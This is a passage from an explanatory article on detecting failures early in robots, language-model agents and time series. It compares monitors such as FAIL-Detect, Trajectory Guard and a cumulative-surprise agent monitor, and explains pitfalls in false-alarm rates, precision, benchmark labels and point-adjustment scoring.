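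The labels can also penalise an early warning. If an engine lasts 200 cycles and starts to wear at cycle 140, the autoencoder trains on everything up to cycle 170 and learns 30 cycles of wear as normal. If it still raised an alarm at cycle 150, the alarm would count as false, because the degraded label starts at cycle 180. Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the split is a heuristic and suggest finding the change point from the data instead.

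### Robots that imitate people

Modern robots often learn a task by imitating human demonstrations. The learned policy uses camera images to plan a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, then plans again. It can fail in many ways, even in a simple task. When a robot puts a square nut on a peg, for example, the nut may slip out of the gripper early or late, or end up tilted on the peg. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that detects failures using only data from successful runs.

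FAIL-Detect scores the robot's observations or planned actions at each step and compares the score with a conformal threshold that varies over the run. One group of successful runs gives the average score at each step. A second group determines how far above that average to set the threshold, based on the largest deviation in each run. If the runs are exchangeable, the limit on false alarms therefore applies to the whole run rather than to each step separately.

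The team compared nine scores. The most consistent was a new score, logpZO, which uses a neural network trained to turn normal observations into standard random noise. The network tends to map unfamiliar observations far from the centre of that noise. The two main baselines were STAC, which checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, and a method that measures an observation's distance to clusters of training observations.

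The team used four simulated tasks, including passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They also changed the conditions, moving the simulated camera 10 cm upwards partway through a run and giving the real robot either a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it or a towel of a new colour.

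*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use whichever score did best in each setting, but an operator would have to choose a score without knowing the results. logpZO was among the three best in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, against 9 for STAC, and took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for STAC.

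The alarms usually sounded before a successful run would have finished, which is a modest standard for an early warning. In the examples Xu and colleagues describe, the alarms often coincided with a visible mistake, such as the gripper losing its hold. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from continuing pointlessly, but it comes too late to prevent the mistake.

#### When the conditions change

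Thresholds calibrated under familiar conditions still worked after the simulated camera moved. On the real robot, they sometimes flagged nearly every run under the new conditions, including the successful ones. The new runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the 5% limit no longer applied. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that they perhaps deserved an alarm. That may be right, but those alarms would reflect how well the robot performed the task and would not predict whether it would fail.

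Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but the team had only 13 or 14 runs to set the band's width in each new condition. That is too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even if the threshold were the highest deviation among 13 runs, the next successful run would have a 1 in 14 (7%) chance of triggering a false alarm.

Robots can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only when unfamiliar observations and uncertainty about what to do next occur together over a short period. It measures how unfamiliar the observations are with random network distillation.

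Römer and colleagues measure uncertainty by sampling many plans for the same moment. A wide spread of plans can mean that the robot has several good options, as when half the plans pass an obstacle clearly on the left and half clearly on the right. They therefore use entropy, which is low when the plans form a few tight clusters and high when they are scattered. In five simulated and real environments, the combined method predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods.

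#### Either sign or both

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (*VLA-FAIL*, 2026) make the opposite choice and raise an alarm when either of two signs appears. One is a large Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer activations and those from its training data. The other is a mismatch between the robot's new plan and the part of its previous plan it hasn't yet carried out.

Suppose each of two signs alone gives a false alarm on 5% of successful runs. Requiring both keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but may miss failures that produce only one sign. Accepting either catches more failures, but the false-alarm rate can reach 10%.

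The team tested two large robot models that follow instructions in words, X-VLA and π0.5, and calibrated each sign at the 5% level using 20 successful runs per task. The results for five of the real-world tasks are below.

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
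| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The false-alarm rates vary far more than the nominal limit suggests. The tests included unfamiliar conditions, and some rates come from very few successes. For X-VLA on Stack T, only about 2% of test runs succeeded, so its false-alarm rate of zero is based on one or two runs. With twenty calibration runs, the threshold is also the highest score among them, so a single odd success can raise it enough that the detector misses most failures. On Blocks with π0.5, the Mahalanobis distance alone caught only 3% of failures, although it ranked runs fairly well when the researchers varied the threshold.

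Seligmann and colleagues also tried FAIL-Detect's logpZO score on the same last-layer activity. They compared the scores by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. logpZO averaged 0.90 for X-VLA and 0.76 for π0.5, while the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.91 and 0.72. logpZO was therefore not clearly better than the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no extra neural network, and the better score varied by task. Neither sign in VLA-FAIL reliably detects a robot that stops smoothly or ignores its instructions.

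### Monitors for language-model agents

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) applies the one-class approach to the plans of language-model agents. Using only 5,752 good plans, Advani trained a detector to match each plan with its task and to rebuild the plan's steps in order. It can therefore flag a plan that doesn't suit its task or whose steps don't fit together. However, Advani used artificial bad plans to choose the threshold for flagging.

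GPT-5 made the bad test plans by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into good plans. For example, a plan for handling a customer's phone account might include a search for new apps to download. The table compares Trajectory Guard with other one-class methods and with language models that judge each plan. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Bad plans caught | False alarms on good plans |
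|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 70% | about 78% |
| One-class support vector machine | 71% | about 73% |
| Variational autoencoder | 57% | about 8% |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 97% | about 10% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 98% | about 6% |

Trajectory Guard performed nearly as well as the judges and took 32 milliseconds per plan, compared with 557 for the fastest judge tested. But inserting steps makes a plan longer, and Advani found that long plans are harder to reconstruct even when they are valid. Trajectory Guard may therefore detect some plans with inserted steps only because they are longer.

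Advani also tested it on two outside collections of faulty runs, where it caught 86% of 3,802 runs and 92% of 184. Neither collection contains normal runs, so the false-alarm rate can't be measured on them, and a detector that always raised an alarm would have caught 100%.

#### A monitor that follows the run

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) shows why that missing rate matters. The study used 2,823 runs of agents based on small Qwen and Llama models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its main monitor operates during the run. A small network predicts the next step from the text, actions and timing of each step, plus the model's confidence in its words, and the prediction error measures surprise.

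The monitor adds up surprise over time, because an agent can drift gradually without any single step looking odd. If $z_t$ is the standardised surprise at step $t$, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa).$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, a surprise of 1 adds 0.5 to the total. If this happens at every step, the total passes a threshold of 3 at the seventh step, although no single step comes near 3. Dubey set the threshold from healthy runs, aiming for false alarms on about 5% of them.

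Most of the failures were artificial ones that Dubey introduced partway through a run. Detection varied greatly between kinds of failure and between datasets.

| Failure introduced | Share detected, lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48% to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Drifting from the goal | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| Garbled tool results | 5% to 50% |
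| Wrong document returned | 0% to 20% |

The monitor was much better at detecting changes in what the agent did than in the content it received. Adding measurements of whether each tool result fitted the request raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59% overall.

The monitor also needs time to collect evidence. When at least nine steps remained after the trouble began, it caught far more failures than a simple Mahalanobis distance did, but with three steps or fewer the difference was small. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first mistake. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 4.8% of these failures, about as many as random alarms would catch.

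After training on healthy Qwen runs, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy Llama runs of the same task and ranked failures barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.527. Retraining it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUC to 0.885. An operator who replaces the model behind an agent therefore has to retrain the monitor on healthy runs from the new model before relying on its alarms.

Failures that arose without Dubey's intervention were even harder to detect. The monitor caught one of three cases in which an agent made up information, and it ranked natural failures at or below chance unless Dubey recalibrated it. Even with a threshold fitted to similar conditions, it raised alarms on 36% of healthy runs. These figures are rough because there were few natural failures, but they suggest that good results on artificial failures may not carry over to ordinary use.

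Dubey compared the monitor with a fixed check that recalculates the agent's stated total from its tool results. On the same runs, the check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with false alarms on 17% of the healthy runs. When the check also confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call, it caught 96% of failures. The check needs no examples of normal behaviour and no threshold, but someone has to know how to calculate the right total and which calls the task requires.

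## How to judge an alarm when nobody has marked the precursors

An operator who knows only which runs failed can still measure how many failures a detector catches, how far in advance it catches them, and how often it raises alarms on normal runs. The operator can also ask experts whether they agree with the alarms. None of these checks can establish whether the detector flagged a real precursor in a particular run.

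Measuring the false-alarm rate takes many normal runs. If a detector raises no alarm in 60 normal runs, its false-alarm rate could still be 5% per run, because a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance of raising no alarm in all 60.

The share of failures caught with enough time to act is a more useful figure than the average lead time, which can mislead. Suppose one detector catches 90% of failures ten minutes ahead, and another catches 20% an hour ahead. If we count missed failures as zero minutes, the averages are 9 and 12 minutes, so the second detector looks better. But if a safe shutdown takes five minutes, the first is far better. If it takes 15 minutes, the first detector's warnings all come too late. Lead time also depends on when we say the failure began, which was unclear for the helicopter gearbox.

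*Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that requires early warning in six medical tasks, such as predicting sepsis. The benchmark leaves out the last 1 to 12 hours of data, depending on the task, which makes it harder for a model to score well by recognising an emergency that has already begun.

### When failures are rare

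Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs fail, and a detector catches 90% of the failures and raises false alarms on 5% of the normal runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or 15%. This share is the detector's *precision*. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, $r$ the share of failures caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

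$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be right. A precision of 15% may still be good enough. The operator has to check 6.5 runs for each failure found, which is worthwhile if a check can prevent the failure and costs less than 1/6.5 as much as the failure.

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, can be far higher on a test set than in use if failures are rarer in use. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector on runs of language-model agents, 87% of which had failed. When the detector was set to flag 10% of the successful runs, 98% of its alarms were right. They calculate that precision would fall to 25% if only 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

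AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. In the medical benchmark, the best model at predicting dangerously high potassium had an AUC of 0.81, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.16. An uninformative model would score about 0.04 on the second measure, since 4% of the patients had the event.

### Many checks in one run

A monitor usually checks a run many times. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 5% would require a rate of about 0.26% per check. Successive checks on the same run usually give similar results, so the actual chance of a false alarm during the run tends to lie between 5% and 64%. Calibrating a conformal threshold on each run's highest score avoids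 this problem.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* reports a simulation that stopped each run as soon as its estimated risk passed 0.5. Monitors trained on final outcomes would have stopped 87% to 93% of the successful runs, compared with about 28% for monitors trained on the first uncorrected critical error.

The researchers then chose thresholds that stopped at most 20% of successful runs. On each of the two benchmarks, the best monitor stopped about 44% of failing runs at or after the critical error. With a limit of 5%, the figure was 23% to 24%. An operator would probably do slightly worse, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same runs they scored.

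An alarm can also switch on and off several times in one run. Keoliya and colleagues count these switches for each patient and measure how abruptly the estimated risk changes within ten minutes. A language model that read the records without further training gave much more erratic estimates than the trained models. But a monitor that always gives the same estimate is perfectly steady, so steadiness alone does not show that a monitor is good.

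### Whether a particular alarm was right

In the example of 10,000 runs, 15% of runs with an alarm fail, compared with 0.1% of runs without one. The alarms are informative as a group, but this comparison can't confirm any single alarm. If the detector raises irrelevant alarms as often on failing runs as on normal ones, about five of the 90 correct alarms are coincidences, and we can't tell from the outcomes which five. Some of the 495 false alarms may also have marked a real danger that passed, as when the pilot corrected a fast approach.

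Expert review can help if the experts also see moments that the detector did not flag. Suppose they find 40% of the flagged moments suspicious. That is good evidence for the detector if they find only 5% of randomly chosen moments suspicious, but weak evidence if they find 35%. The experts should work without knowing which moments the detector flagged, as the captain did when reviewing ADOPT's four flights.

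Agreement about where a run went wrong is weak evidence that the marked step made failure more likely. In the web-agent study, a language model and human reviewers each marked the critical error in 150 failed runs, and 80% of the model's choices were within one step of the reviewers' choices. This shows that the model can apply the reviewers' definition of a critical error. But when Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents, they found that the marked step was often not the one that made failure more likely.

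### Flaws in the benchmarks

Researchers often compare detectors on public datasets in which someone has marked the anomalies. A high score shows that a detector finds the marked stretches, which need not be precursors to anything. The marks can also be poor.

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA and others. They found that many anomalies were trivially easy to detect, some datasets contained far too many anomalies, and some labels were wrong. In a record of New York taxi demand, for example, the labels mark five anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a blizzard, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label, such as Independence Day. The benchmark would count a detector's correct alarms on those events as false.

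They also showed that a single line of code could find the anomalies in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86%), but they used the labels to choose the best settings for each series. The result shows that the anomalies are simple to describe, but not that one line of code would find them in new data.

Many anomalies also come near the end of a record, so a detector can score well by flagging the last point. Wu and Keogh call this *run-to-failure bias*. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) argues that the pattern may be natural, because systems usually work normally before they fail. A detector should still have to beat a rule that always flags the end.

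#### Point adjustment

A scoring rule called *point adjustment* made weak detectors look much better than they were. If a detector flags any point in a marked anomaly, the rule gives it credit for the entire anomaly, because one alert during a fault may be enough for someone to respond.

Suppose a record has 1,000 steps, 100 of which form a single anomaly, and a detector flags each step at random with probability 3%. On average it flags three steps inside the anomaly and 27 outside.

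| | Precision | Share of anomalous steps found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 10% | 3% | 0.05 |
| After adjustment, if it flags at least one anomalous step | 79% | 100% | 0.88 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and is 1 for a perfect detector. The random detector has a 95% chance of flagging at least one anomalous step and so getting the higher score. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that random scores could match the best published methods under this rule. The effect varies with the data. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos compared a random score with 32 detectors on their own benchmark. The random score ranked only 26th under point adjustment, though it still beat several of the detectors.

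Point adjustment also gives an alarm at the end of an anomaly the same credit as one at the start. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes an alternative that counts an anomaly as found only if the alarm comes within its first few steps. This rewards quick detection but still gives no credit for a warning before the anomaly begins.

#### Newer benchmarks and scores

Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR archive, which has 250 series with one anomaly each. Liu and Paparrizos object that real data usually contain several anomalies, and that marking only the most prominent one creates new labelling errors. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, which they checked by eye and with detection algorithms. Some of these series come from multi-sensor data, and Liu and Paparrizos kept the ones on which existing detectors scored well. This choice may favour anomalies that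 current methods can find.

One recommended score, VUS-PR, is based on the precision-recall curve and allows some tolerance around the edges of each anomaly. By this measure, simple statistical methods took more than half of the top 12 places on single-sensor data. Neural networks did better on multi-sensor data.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random detectors could score nearly as well as real ones on the metrics that replaced point adjustment. On the UCR archive, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of series, whichever metric Lyu used. The best of 41 random attempts came that close on 98% of series under affiliation-F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly, and on about 60% under AUC, but on only 8% under VUS-PR.

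AUC is easier to inflate than precision because a random score that drifts slowly may happen to be high throughout the one anomaly. That score will probably be high at many normal points too, which lowers its precision because anomalies make up only about 0.3% of a typical series. Lyu chose the best attempt separately for each series. Choosing one attempt for the whole archive would inflate the result much less, because luck tends to average out over 250 series.

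The newer benchmarks have not fully replaced the old ones. *PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD and drops point adjustment, but *HCFM* (2026) still uses the NASA data alongside the UCR archive. According to *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026), four datasets in TSB-AD, including Yahoo's, still have some of the original flaws.

### Run length and other simple rivals

Language-model agents also show trivial anomalies, because failed runs often differ from successful ones in length. Naagarajan and Streif measured how well such simple features separate the two in 660 customer-service runs by a small Llama model, of which only 64 succeeded. The failures were *silent*, meaning that the agent left the task undone but nothing crashed.

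| What the detector uses | AUC, all runs | AUC, airline tasks | AUC, retail tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.670 | not reported | not reported |
| Verdict of a language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Distance of internal activity from successful runs | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

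Naagarajan and Streif emphasise that internal activity beat transcript length, but the number of steps is a stronger baseline. It did almost as well as internal activity on the airline tasks and was clearly worse only on the retail tasks. All these scores come from complete runs, so they measure how well a detector recognises a failure afterwards. An operator who wants an early warning doesn't yet know how long the run will be.

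Most of the failures were *omissions*, in which the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human when it could still have done the task. An agent can give up early without repeating itself. A detector that looked only for repeated tool calls found repetition in 27% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so it could not detect most failures.

The judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, read each transcript and classified 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by its confidence did no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and both successful and failed runs can end with a polite handover. This test used only one model and one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a study by Advani in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded an AUC of 0.65 on a similar benchmark. A judge that could inspect the database would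 have better evidence, as Dubey's fixed check of totals and tool calls did.

Simple rules can also appear to locate the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of tasks with many omissions, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every method that Naagarajan and Streif tested. This is mostly because of how omissions are labelled. An omission has no action that makes the task impossible, so the labelling rule marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Replaying 596 failures revealed such an action in only 66 of them (11%). On failures with such an action, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

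A failure can have a precursor even if no action made the task impossible. For example, an early misunderstanding may make an agent more likely to give up on a task it could still complete. Some methods for locating errors can also do better than a simple baseline. On a set of failed runs by teams of agents, one published system picked the step labelled as the error 52% of the time, compared with 16% for always picking the first step.

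Evaluators can handle run length by comparing a detector with a simple rule or by removing differences in length from the data. Keoliya and colleagues do the second, choosing their prediction times so that patients with and without the adverse event have records of similar length. Otherwise a model could learn that patients with long records tend to be healthier.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence for the claims people base on it. A claim needs suitable evidence, a standard of comparison and a way to validate it. In the customer-service tasks, a longer transcript that still omitted the database would not have helped the judge. They also warn that logs with the same structure may mean different things, which is another reason to recalibrate a detector for each new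 agent.

### When acting on an alarm removes the evidence

Suppose the operator in the example of 10,000 runs checks every run that triggers an alarm, and each check prevents any failure that was coming. The log will then contain 585 alarms, none followed by a failure. Someone who didn't know about the checks would conclude that every alarm was false. Counting all 585 as successes would also be wrong, because a detector that flagged 585 runs at random would leave the same record.

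Ten failures remain with the real detector and about 94 with the random one. If the operator knows that about 100 would have happened without any checks, they can estimate that the real detector prevented about 90 and the random one about 6. These estimates are reliable only if nothing else changed, such as the supplier of the bearings.

The operator can get better evidence by recording alarms for a while without acting on them, or by acting on a randomly chosen half. In the second case, about 45 of the roughly 292 alarms left alone would come before a failure, which would put the detector's precision at 15%, give or take about two percentage points. But the operator would have allowed those preventable failures, which is unacceptable for aircraft or patients. An inspection may provide evidence at less risk. If a mechanic opens the bearing and finds damage, the alarm had a real basis, even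 though nobody can know whether the bearing would have seized on that trip.

Software is easier to test. The web-agent researchers only simulated stopping their runs, so they knew how each one ended. An engineer can also restart an agent several times from just before an alarm, with and without the intervention. Logged runs alone show what happened without an intervention, but not whether one would have helped.

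Preventing failures can also corrupt the data used to train the next detector. In the earlier figures for the cart, 15 of 50 trips with an overheated bearing ended in a breakdown. If checks prevent all 15, the new log will contain 50 trips with an overheated bearing and no breakdowns among them, while the cart still breaks down on a few other trips. A detector trained on those outcomes would associate overheating with a lower chance of breakdown. The operator therefore has to log every intervention and keep those trips from counting as ordinary successes.
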